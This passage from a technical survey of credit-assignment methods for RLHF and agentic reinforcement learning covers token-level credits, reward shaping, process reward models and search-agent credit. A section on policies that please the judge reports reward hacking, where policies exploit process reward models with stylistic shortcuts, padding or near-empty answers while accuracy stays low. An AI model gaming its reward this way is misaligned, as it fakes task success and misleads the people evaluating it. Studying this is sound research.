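The simplest division is an equal one, which pays 0.01 per token if a 100-token response scores 1. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use equal shares as a baseline for their own method, Attention Based Credit (ABC). ABC pays more to the tokens that the reward model attends to. Attention weights set how much each token contributes to a transformer's internal state at another position. ABC takes the weights from the reward model's last layer at the moment it computes the score, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. With $\alpha_t$ as the weight on token $t$, the credit is

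$$c_t = \alpha_t\, R(x,y)$$

The reward model already computes these attention weights, so ABC adds almost no computation. But the weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the final score. For example, a rude sentence in an otherwise good answer still gets a positive reward.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows negative credits by using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SCAR splits the response into units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences, and uses the reward model to score versions of the response with some units blanked out. A unit's contribution is the change in score when SCAR restores it, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which SCAR could restore the units.

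Suppose a reward model for positive film reviews gives 0 to a blank text, −0.2 to "not", −1 to "bad" and 0.4 to "not bad". Restoring "bad" first lowers the score by 1, and restoring it after "not" raises the score by 0.6, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is −0.2. Restoring "not" lowers the score by 0.2 if it comes back first and raises it by 1.4 if it comes back second, so its value is 0.6. The two values add up to the final score of 0.4.

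An exact calculation for $N$ units needs $2^N$ scores. SCAR instead arranges the units in a hierarchy and computes Owen values, adding or removing distant groups of units as whole blocks, so the number of scores grows with $N^2$. It assigns each unit's credit to the unit's last token.

S2T-RLHF divides the reward in two stages, first among the sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence.

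### Credits that follow the text as it grows

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the reward model's scores for unfinished text. Each token earns the change in score that it causes:

$$c_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the reward model scores the prompt alone at 0.2, and the text so far at 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 after the first, second and third tokens. RED assigns the three tokens rewards of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6. These add up to 0.8, the final score minus the prompt's score. Every response to this prompt has the same 0.2 subtracted from its final score, so their ranking doesn't change.

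RED needs no extra training, but it relies on the reward model to score prefixes, a task the model was not trained for. It also doesn't help when a verifier gives 0 to every unfinished solution, because the whole reward still arrives at the end. Cao and colleagues likewise note that SCAR may not suit rule-based rewards that check only a final answer.

Zhong and colleagues take token credits from a second language model. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a copy of the starting model with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. It then runs PPO with the credit

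$$c_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

at every token, together with the usual KL penalty (with strength $\beta_2$) and a reward model's score at the last token. A token earns a positive credit if preference training made it more likely.

The justification comes from the best possible policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*$, and its value function $V^*$, which includes the penalty. When the next prefix follows with certainty from the current one,

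$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The log-ratio therefore measures how much a token improves the best achievable outcome, plus any immediate reward. RTO uses the DPO model in place of $\pi^*$, so its credits are only as accurate as that model.

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in the formula both equal $\beta$, the credit and the KL penalty combine into $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{dpo}})$. RTO is then ordinary PPO with the DPO model as its reference, and some of its benefit could come from a better reference model.

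*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* trains a reward model to score short segments of text. A new segment starts where the language model is uncertain about the next token. The method combines the segment scores into one score per response and fits these combined scores to ordinary comparisons of whole responses. A single comparison doesn't determine how to divide the combined score, because segment scores of 0.3 and 0.7 fit a labeler's choice as well as 0.7 and 0.3. The reward model can distinguish these cases only by learning which kinds of segment recur in preferred responses.

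### When early rewards preserve the best policy

Paying rewards early is risky, because a policy might learn to collect them without finishing well. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this can't change which policy is best if the extra rewards have a particular form, called potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and set it to 0 once the response has ended. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

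$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the later potentials cancel in the sum of these rewards, leaving only $-\Phi(s_1)$, which depends only on the prompt. The total reward therefore shifts by the same amount for every response to a prompt, so the best policy does not change.

RED has exactly this form, with the reward model's prefix score as the potential. In the example, the potentials are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and finally 0, so the extra rewards are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.4. Adding the final reward of 1.0 to the last one gives +0.6, as before. The state and the next token fully determine each credit, because a text prefix contains all the shorter prefixes. The credits therefore fit the theorem's usual setting, although Li and colleagues describe them as depending on more than the current state.

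### How a value model cancels the shaping

A guarantee about the best policy doesn't mean that training reaches it any faster. Under shaped rewards, the value of a prefix falls from $V(s_t)$ to $V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)$. If the value model has learned this, the new temporal-difference error is

$$\delta'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma\big[V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \delta_t$$

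All the potentials cancel. The advantages are then the same as without shaping, at $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and at every other λ.

At $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, shaping also adds no bias to the update before the value model has adjusted. The advantage is $R(x,y) - \Phi(s_t) - V(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a second baseline, which can make the update more or less noisy.

When λ is below 1, shaping has a stronger effect until the value model adjusts. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the value model predicts 0.6 for every prefix in the RED example.

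| Token | RED credit | Advantage with only the final reward | Advantage with RED, value model not adjusted | Advantage with RED, value model adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 0.361 | 0.205 | 0.361 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.380 | −0.100 | 0.380 |
| 3 | +0.6 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |

RED's appendix proves that shaping doesn't change exact advantages, but it also says that shaping allows faster convergence. Both can be true only if the value model is imperfect. RED's experiments used $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, and shaping could have such an effect with these settings.

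Shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the value model's initial predictions, so RED in effect starts PPO with the reward model's prefix scores added to those predictions. This helps if the scores track quality. But Yuan and colleagues found that in long reasoning, initializing the value model from a reward model made responses collapse. RED's experiments capped sequences at 512 to 1,024 tokens, where this problem is less severe.

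The limit on shaping is even clearer in RLOO, which uses only a response's total reward. RED lowers every total for a prompt by the same amount. The leave-one-out baseline cancels this shift, so the advantages shouldn't change. Yet Li and colleagues report that RED raised RLOO's average reward from −0.079 to 0.253 on Nectar, a set of chat prompts with ranked responses. They describe their training algorithm in detail only for PPO. The difference must come from chance variation between runs or from an implementation of RLOO that uses the token credits separately.

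### Credits that depend on later tokens

The papers on ABC and SCAR also appeal to the 1999 theorem, but their credits don't meet its condition that a potential depend only on the prefix. Chan and colleagues define their potential as the final score times the share of attention on the tokens so far. Two responses with the same beginning can have different final scores and attention weights, so this quantity can have two values for one prefix.

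Cao and colleagues prove the weaker result that SCAR's credits add up to each response's original total reward. The same policy is therefore best under both reward schemes. But PPO may still not move towards that policy, because its update for each token ignores rewards from earlier tokens.

We can derive the resulting bias from the policy gradient. This is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Suppose the credits $c_1, \dots, c_T$ add up to $R(x,y)$, and let $C_t = c_1 + \dots + c_{t-1}$ be the credit already paid to earlier tokens. At $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and leaving out the KL penalty, the multiplier for token $t$ is

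$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} c_k - V(s_t) = R(x,y) - C_t - V(s_t)$$

The value prediction drops out on average, so the expected update is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

If the prefix alone determines $C_t$, the second term is zero, as it is for any baseline. If $C_t$ also depends on token $t$ or what follows it, the term is generally nonzero, which biases the update. A better value model can't remove this bias, because its prediction depends only on the prefix.

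The film review example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose the policy has written "not" and chooses between "bad" and "good" as its last word. The reward model gives 1 to "good" by itself and −0.8 to "not good", and the other scores are as before.

| Review | Final score | Shapley credit for "not" | Shapley credit for the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| "not good" | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |

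The reward model scores "not bad" 1.2 higher than "not good". But PPO's update for the last word uses −0.2 for "bad" and +0.2 for "good", so it makes "good" more likely. The benefit of choosing "bad" was assigned to the earlier word "not", where it can't influence the choice of the last word. More samples don't help, because the update is wrong on average.

SCAR can mix its credits with the ordinary final reward, and it used 80% Shapley credit on two of its three tasks. In this example, that mixture still favours "good" by 0.08. The update is in the right direction only if the Shapley share is below 75%.

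SCAR's credits do not cause this bias if each unit adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the text around it, because each credit then depends only on its own unit. SCAR should therefore work best when the score is close to a sum of separate parts, as it may be for the sentiment of many film reviews, and worst when later text changes the meaning of earlier text.

ABC has the same problem for a different reason. Suppose one ending gives a response a score of 1.0 and receives 60% of the reward model's attention, while another gives it 0.8 and receives 90%. The credits for the endings are 0.60 and 0.72, so PPO trains the policy toward the worse one.

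Even dividing the reward equally can bias the update, because each token's share depends on the response's final length. Suppose a policy has written nine tokens and can stop at the tenth or continue to the twentieth, and both responses would score 1. If it stops, the tenth token receives 0.1. If it continues, the remaining 11 tokens receive 0.05 each, or 0.55 in total. At λ = 1, PPO therefore favours the longer response. If both would score −1, it favours the shorter one.

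Adding $C_t$ back to the multiplier removes the bias but also undoes the division, because every token again gets the full final reward. The theorem by He and colleagues supports this estimator.

| Method | What determines a token's credit | Can the credit depend on later tokens? | Effect on the total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Final score and length | Yes | None |
| ABC | Reward model's attention | Yes | None |
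| SCAR | Scores with units left out | Yes | None |
| RED | Change in prefix score | No | Subtracts the prompt's score |
| RTO | DPO model's log-ratio | No | Adds the DPO model's log-ratio for the whole response |

RTO avoids this bias, but it changes the goal of training, because two responses with the same reward-model score can receive different total rewards. Zhong and colleagues' sample-efficiency theorem covers an idealised version that learns a linear token reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the practical version finds the best policy for the original reward.

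Segment scores cause no bias from later tokens if PPO receives each score at the end of its segment and the score depends only on the text up to that point. Spreading a segment's score back over its tokens lets an early token's credit depend on later tokens, but only within the segment. S2T-RLHF's two-stage division keeps this dependence within a sentence only if each sentence's share does not depend on the sentences after it.

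### What the experiments with ABC, RED and SCAR show

Chan et al. and Cao et al. both tested giving every token an equal share of the final reward, which changes when the reward arrives but adds no information about which tokens mattered. They used film reviews, Reddit summaries and dialogue. Chan et al. report the average reward during training, while Cao et al. report the reward on test prompts after training. The two summarization experiments also used different models, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

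| Study and task | Final reward only | Equal shares | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| ABC, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| ABC, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| SCAR, film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| SCAR, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| SCAR, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

ABC and SCAR beat the final reward alone on every task. Dividing the reward equally among the tokens had much less consistent effects. It hurt on film reviews and helped on dialogue in the ABC study, and did the reverse in the SCAR study. Equal shares achieved most of ABC's improvement on dialogue, so better timing explains more of that improvement than the attention weights do.

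Chan and colleagues also required longer film reviews, raising the length in steps from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As the reviews got longer, ordinary PPO became less stable and more of its runs failed. Every method that divided the reward among the tokens stayed stable, including the one that gave each token an equal share. This fits with how GAE weakens a late reward's effect on the advantages of earlier tokens when λ is below 1. The team did little tuning, so better settings might have stabilised ordinary PPO too.

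They also found that ABC lowered the value model's loss, and concluded that the model's estimates were more accurate. But the loss can also fall because less reward is left to predict. If the reward is split equally among the tokens, only half of it remains halfway through a response. Predicting a quantity half as large gives a quarter of the squared error, even if the value model has learned nothing more about the response. ABC also gives some of the reward before the last token, so this may explain part of the drop in loss.

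Other judges also favored the methods that had raised reward-model scores. In the 2024 dialogue experiment, an automated judge preferred ABC's responses to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time. But ABC's gains didn't replicate well. In RED's experiments on Nectar, also in 2024, ABC scored below ordinary PPO with both Llama models tested. Language-model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to ordinary PPO's 61.2% of the time and its dialogue responses 56.3% of the time. Against ABC, SCAR's win rates were 60.3% for summaries and 54.9% for dialogue.

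RED's largest gain was on Nectar with the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, where the average reward rose from 1.455 with PPO to 3.475. GPT-4 preferred RED's response in 33.0% of cases and PPO's in 19.5%, and the rest were ties. RED's policy moved further from the reference model early in training, so its higher reward may partly reflect larger updates.

Li and colleagues then added random noise to the token credits, as large as the natural variation of the credits within each response, and adjusted the last credit to keep the total the same. RED still beat ordinary PPO, which they take as evidence that the division needn't be optimal. The test shows that RED tolerates random errors, but it gives little evidence about systematic ones. Random noise mostly averages out because it is unrelated to the policy's choices, whereas a reward model that consistently overrates certain phrases at the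 start of a response makes an error that doesn't average out.

In the same paper, 20 people judged whether token credits looked reasonable, and they approved 97% of the examples. They judged only whether the most important words stood out, which doesn't test whether the credits predict what the policy should do differently.

### Separating timing from information in RTO

RTO has the most useful controls. Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares responses. The scores below are win rates, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

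| Method | When the DPO credits arrive | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No DPO credits | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| DDPO | All at the end token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | At the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO | At every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RS-PPO | At every token, with their total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |

DPO alone scored 17.40 on AlpacaEval 2 and 13.2 on Arena-Hard. SimPO, which also learns directly from preferences, scored 25.46 and 14.5, so RTO's lead over SimPO was small on AlpacaEval 2 and larger on Arena-Hard.

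RTO and DDPO use the same DPO credits and give each response the same total reward, so comparing them controls for the extra model. Giving the credits at each token instead of at the end raised the scores by 5.9 and 7.2 points. The gain could come from receiving reward earlier or from knowing which tokens the credit belongs to. Spreading the same total equally over the tokens would separate the two explanations.

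RS-PPO keeps PPO's training objective by subtracting the response's total DPO credit at the last token, so the total reward equals the ordinary reward-model score. This is exact potential-based shaping, with the sum of the DPO credits so far as the potential. RS-PPO did about as well as RTO, so RTO's gains don't depend on changing the total reward. Because of the cancellation described above, RS-PPO would have the same advantages as PPO with the same final reward if its value model had fully adjusted. If RS-PPO's lead over PPO came from shaping, the value model in these runs had not fully adjusted.

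But the comparison between RS-PPO and the PPO run in the table isn't controlled. Only RS-PPO had token-level information from an 8-billion-parameter DPO model, and its reward model had 1 billion parameters, while PPO's had 8 billion. A fairer baseline would give PPO the same small reward model and use the DPO model in some other way, for example as the reference policy.

Zhong and colleagues also trained both methods on fractions of the dataset. RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth as much data, and kept improving after PPO had levelled off.

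### How finely should the reward be divided?

In RTO's results, giving the same credits per token worked better than giving them per sentence, and both worked better than giving them at the end. Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for token rewards. A learner looking for the best response of $H$ tokens, with $A$ options at each position, may have to try all $A^H$ responses if it only gets a score for the whole response. With token rewards it needs about $A^{\xi+1}$, where $\xi$ is small if an expert model gives the best response a high probability. In their illustration, with $A = 2$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 1$, this reduces the number from eight to four.

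In this argument, however, the learner receives the expert's true log-probability for every token, which gives it $H$ measurements per response instead of one. The result shows that accurate token rewards are valuable, but not that dividing a single score produces them.

S2T-RLHF argues for coarser units, on the grounds that preferences between whole responses are noisy and dividing them too finely amplifies the noise. But division by itself doesn't change the ratio of noise to signal. If a score of 1 has an error of 0.5, dividing it equally among 100 tokens gives each token a credit of 0.01 with an error of 0.005.

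Errors in dividing the reward among the tokens do make the noise worse. Suppose a response's score rises by 1 over 100 tokens, and each prefix score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A token's credit is the difference between two prefix scores, so its error has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The average credit is only 0.01, so the noise is 14 times the signal. If RED instead assigned credit once per sentence, with five sentences of 20 tokens each, the average credit would be 0.2, which is larger than the error of about 0.14.

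Errors in the tokens' credits harm PPO most at low λ. When λ is close to 1, the advantage sums many neighbouring credits, and most of the errors cancel.

The two positions are therefore compatible. A DPO model learns a probability for every token, so moving its credits to the end of a sentence discards information about which tokens they belong to. A method that starts from one score for the whole response has to estimate how to divide the credit, and its estimates may be reliable for sentences but not for tokens.

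In SCAR's comparison on summaries of up to 53 tokens, credits for phrases worked about as well as credits for single tokens, although the paper shows only one run of each version because repeating the token version would have taken too much compute. Training with phrase credits took 7 GPU-hours per 1,000 steps, compared with 48 for token credits. Long responses would require even larger units. The number of reward-model scores SCAR's approximation needs grows with the square of the number of units, so a response with 500 sentences would need on the order of 250,000 scores even if each unit were a whole sentence.

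## When is it worth judging the intermediate steps?

A verifier may score a failed solution 0 even if nine of its ten steps were sound, and dividing that 0 among the tokens doesn't help. A process reward model, which is a network that scores each step, adds evidence that the final reward doesn't contain. Its scores can estimate either whether a step is correct or whether it makes success more likely. The second matters more for PPO, because a step's advantage is the change it makes in the chance of success.

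### Correct steps and useful steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of mathematical solutions. A step was neutral if it was appropriate, correct and easy to check, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. At first, each solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. The team then switched to solutions written in advance, and labelers stopped at the first negative step.

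For example, suppose a policy has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and succeeds 60% of the time. Here are four possible first steps, with invented success rates:

| First step | Correct? | Chance of success after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100." | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| "There are 50 pairs, and each adds up to 101." | Yes | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| "Add them one at a time, starting with 1 + 2 = 3." | Yes | 0.20 | −0.40 |
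| "The answer is 5,050, because all such sums end in 50." | No | 0.98 | +0.38 |

A judge that scores steps for correctness would accept adding numbers one at a time, even though this usually leads to a slip, and would reject a lucky guess. A judge that scores steps for progress towards the right answer would accept the guess and reject the slow addition. Rewarding progress raises the final reward, but a developer who wants sound reasoning may still prefer to penalise the guess.

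Labelling rules can mix a step's correctness with its usefulness. *VersaPRM* (2025) separates good steps from correct but redundant ones, but it counts a logical step as good even if it turns out to lead in the wrong direction.

### What other step scores estimate

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method covered in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, replaces human labels with sampled continuations. It labels a step correct if enough continuations from that point reach the right answer. Although the label is attached to one step, it estimates the value of the whole prefix. With a threshold of one half, the lucky guess in the example would count as correct and adding one number at a time would count as incorrect. On a harder problem, a step that tripled the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 would still count as incorrect.

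Progress rewards avoid this problem by using the change in the chance of success, as VinePPO does. That chance depends on which policy finishes the solution. In an undated proposal, ElFadeel uses an independent "prover" policy instead of the one in training. A stronger prover may succeed more often after a good step even when the policy in training always fails. A prover that recovers from any mistake would be useless, because its success rate would never change. A prover's scores can also favour plans that it can finish but the policy in training can't.

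PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns step scores from final outcomes during reinforcement learning, without step labels. It trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ so that the score

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is high for responses that the verifier accepts and low for the others. This score is a sum of one term per token, and PRIME uses each term as that token's reward, alongside the final reward. The terms up to token $t$ add up to

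$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\phi(x,y')/\beta} \,\middle|\, y'_{\le t} = y_{\le t}\right]$$

PRIME rewards each token by the change in a kind of average score over the ways the reference model could finish the response, with extra weight on high-scoring endings. The reward therefore estimates progress rather than correctness. RTO's token rewards have the same form but are learned from preference pairs. PRIME keeps training its scorer on the policy's new responses, which helps the scorer keep up as the policy changes, but each response still provides only one outcome to learn from.

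*GRPO-VPS* appends the correct answer after each segment of a response and measures the probability the model gives it, which requires neither continuations nor a second network. This estimates whether the model could answer correctly at that point, but a good plan may raise the chance of eventual success without immediately making the answer more probable.

### Policies that learn to please the judge

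If a policy received the value of its prefix as a reward after every step, restating the problem ten times in the example would earn it about 6 points (10 × 0.6) without any progress. Rewarding changes in value removes this incentive, because restating the problem doesn't change the value. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, instead values a state by its lowest future step score, so many safe steps can't make up for one bad one.

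Neither rule helps if the judge is wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9, close to the maximum, while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

The two judges encouraged different behaviour. Skywork's model predicts the chance of success, and the team used its last-step score. Policies trained on it wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. Qwen's model looks for the first error, and the team used its lowest step score. Policies trained on it wrote very little, which left few errors to find. Taking the lowest score may therefore discourage padding but encourage empty answers.

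The team also tested the judges before any training by pairing solutions with unrelated questions. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly stayed high.

These experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems that are very hard for a model of that size, and gave no reward for correct answers. They show that a policy can exploit these judges, but the damage might be smaller if a verifier also checked the final answer. But the verifier would offer little protection on prompts where every response fails, because only the judge's scores would differ between responses.

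Errors in the training labels are one source of such weaknesses. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter language model to label the steps of a system that retrieves documents. When the researchers labelled 50 of the system's trajectories by hand, 84% of their labels matched the model's.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues against using learned judges at all, on the grounds that they let models game the reward again after automatic answer checkers had put a stop to it. It proposes checking each step with a program instead. Such a program can reliably check whether a step returned a list of dates, for example, but not whether those dates were useful.

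Formal checks can also reject good steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels proof steps by translating them into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In one case the mathematics was sound, but the translation named a library theorem in a form the installed version didn't accept, so the step counted as an error.

Other safeguards limit how much a policy can gain by repeating itself. *EG-GRPO* (2026) rewards a search agent for each piece of evidence only when it first appears. *STAMP* (2026) caps the credit for each step and sets the overall limit by how much evidence a question needs, regardless of the number of steps. These limits reduce the harm from a bad judgement but don't correct the judgement itself.

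### Why tool use makes credit assignment harder

Agents that use tools take many turns, and the result of each turn depends on software outside the model. Zhang gives these typical lengths:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| ALFWorld (text-based household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated shop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
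| SWE-bench (fixing software) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

A judge can often check an algebraic step directly, but how useful a search is depends on what it returns. Even a search that finds nothing may have been the best choice given what the agent knew. Of the 42 papers that Zhang coded in full, 32 propose ways to address the difficulty of checking single steps, and 19 address limits on replaying them.

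Good searches can also lose credit because of later mistakes. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) calls this credit conflation. Suppose four of eight rollouts find a document that contains the answer, but only one of those four answers correctly. Two of the other four answer correctly from memory. The average reward is 0.375, so the advantages of the four rollouts that found the document add up to 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = −0.5 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. GRPO therefore makes their searches less likely.

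If those rates hold in general, this update is right for the current policy, which does worse after finding the document. But it discourages a search that would help once the policy learned to read the document properly. The paper's fix shifts part of the blame from the search to the answer. It also gives less credit to redundant searches and to correct answers that don't use evidence the agent could have found.

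Assigning credit to the right step matters as much as measuring it. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) found that credit for retrieved evidence worked best when it went to the search that found the evidence and complemented the final reward. A stricter definition of evidence didn't always make the credit more useful. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps GRPO's final advantage but gives more of it to the search rounds that a language model judges most important. This beat GRPO by 6.3% with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 5.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one. But a method that only rescales the final advantage can't credit any step when that advantage is zero.

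### What restoring a state can prove

Zhang's survey shows how we can measure an action's effect if we can restore exactly the same state before each trial. We run the original action from that state, then restore the state and run an alternative action. The survey proves that if the same policy finishes both branches under the same rules and the same verifier scores them, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. That effect can change if we choose a different alternative action or use a different policy for the rest of the task.

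The negative result shows that a text log may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between a main server and a backup, and something missing from the log determines its choice. Half the time it chooses each server, and it always succeeds. Both of the following worlds would produce this log:

| Server the agent chose | Recorded reward | Reward with the other server, world A | Reward with the other server, world B |
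|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, choosing the backup instead of the main server raises the reward by 1 in the first case and doesn't change it in the second, so its average effect is +0.5. In world B, the average effect is −0.5. A language model can't determine from the log which world produced it, however capable the model is.

The example works because something outside the log influenced both the choice and what each server would have done. This can happen if the log leaves out a screenshot, or if another program made the choice. It is less of a problem when training software records everything the policy reads. The policy then samples its action at random given that text, so anything hidden can affect the choice only through the text. Comparing many episodes with the same history would show the action's average effect, but in a task of 50 turns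 the same history almost never occurs twice. Researchers can create those repeats by restoring a state.

Even when no outside software is involved, feeding the earlier text back to the policy may not exactly reproduce its internal state. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results differ by chance.

### Checking a judge's choice with continuations

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, which uses a judge only to choose which part of a trajectory to test. Continuations then determine the credit, so a policy can't earn it just by producing steps the judge favors.

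ProVer starts from a GRPO group of eight rollouts in which one, two or three succeeded. It takes the shortest successful rollout and asks a language model to compare it with the failures. This judge can search the failed rollouts and inspect particular turns. It picks a segment of up to four turns that seems to avoid or solve a problem that several failures share. The software then restores the state before the segment and the state after it, and the current policy completes the task eight times from each. With $\hat V_{\text{before}}$ and $\hat V_{\text{after}}$ as the two success rates, the new advantage for each token in the segment is

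$$\hat A = \left(R - \bar R\right) + \max\left(0,\; \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}\right)$$

For example, if two of the eight rollouts succeeded, each token in a successful one starts with an advantage of 0.75. If the policy succeeds in three of eight continuations from the start of the segment and six of eight from its end, the segment's tokens get an extra 0.375. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

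Keeping only positive differences introduces bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a segment has no effect and the policy succeeds half the time both before and after it. The difference will still be positive by chance about 40% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.10. This bonus is small compared with the ordinary advantage of at least 0.625 for these successful rollouts, but more training doesn't remove the bias.

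The team trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, a set of questions that require searches of Wikipedia. These are the average success rates over the three tasks:

| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.07 | 60.12 |
| GRPO with as many rollouts as ProVer | 53.60 | 59.79 |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state | 55.53 | 59.90 |
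| SPO-chain, which samples continuations at fixed points | 50.45 | 60.55 |
| CriticSearch, which turns a judge's verdicts directly into credit | 54.26 | 62.28 |
| ProVer | 59.43 | 64.40 |

ProVer's relative gains over GRPO are 9.91% and 7.12%, or 5.4 and 4.3 points. The second row shows that enlarging GRPO's groups with the same number of extra rollouts didn't help. A stronger control would have used those rollouts on additional tasks, since a larger group mainly improves a baseline that was already fairly good.

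Choosing the segment well seems essential. With a random choice in place of the judge, the 4B model averaged 59.7, slightly below GRPO. Only 19.5% of random segments on SearchQA had a positive estimate, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments that judges chose.

A stronger judge didn't reliably help. The SearchQA score was 47.0 with GPT-5.4 mini, the default judge, and 43.8 with the larger GPT-5.4. The team suggests that the best judge depends on the task, but part of this gap may be chance variation between training runs. The paper's error bars don't measure that variation because they cover three evaluations of each trained model.

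### Scoring the evidence that a search finds

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, avoid continuations by measuring whether retrieved documents make a known correct answer more likely. If $D$ is the set of documents found so far and $y^*$ is a reference answer of $L$ tokens, its score is

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell})$$

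A frozen copy of the current policy computes this score from only the question and the documents. It leaves out the agent's reasoning and search queries because the policy could otherwise raise the score by hinting at possible answers. Rewording a thought or a query can affect the score only if it changes which documents the search returns.

In the version that performed best overall, the agent may search up to three times, and search $k$ earns

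$$U_k = \frac{\Phi(D_3) - \Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}$$

Suppose the score starts at −8 and is −4, −7 and −7 after the three searches. The first search earns (−7 + 8)/6, or about 0.17, the second earns −0.5 and the third earns 0. The first search raised the score by 4 but gets credit only for the overall gain of 1, because the second search brought in misleading documents.

Apart from scaling, $\Phi(D_3)$ acts as an extra final reward for the evidence as a whole, and $\Phi(D_{k-1})$ is its baseline, as in an advantage estimate with λ = 1. This extra reward changes the training objective because an agent can earn it even when its answer is wrong.

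The method then compares each search with the same-numbered search in four other rollouts, limits the result and multiplies it by 0.1, so the credit for a search stays between −0.2 and 0.2. A search that returns no new documents can't earn positive credit. The credit applies to the query and the reasoning before it, while the final answer depends only on the ordinary reward.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of questions:

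| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.19 | 37.82 |
| RLOO | 35.43 | 40.56 |
| GiGPO | 36.96 | 41.09 |
| Evidence-based credit | 38.22 | 42.62 |

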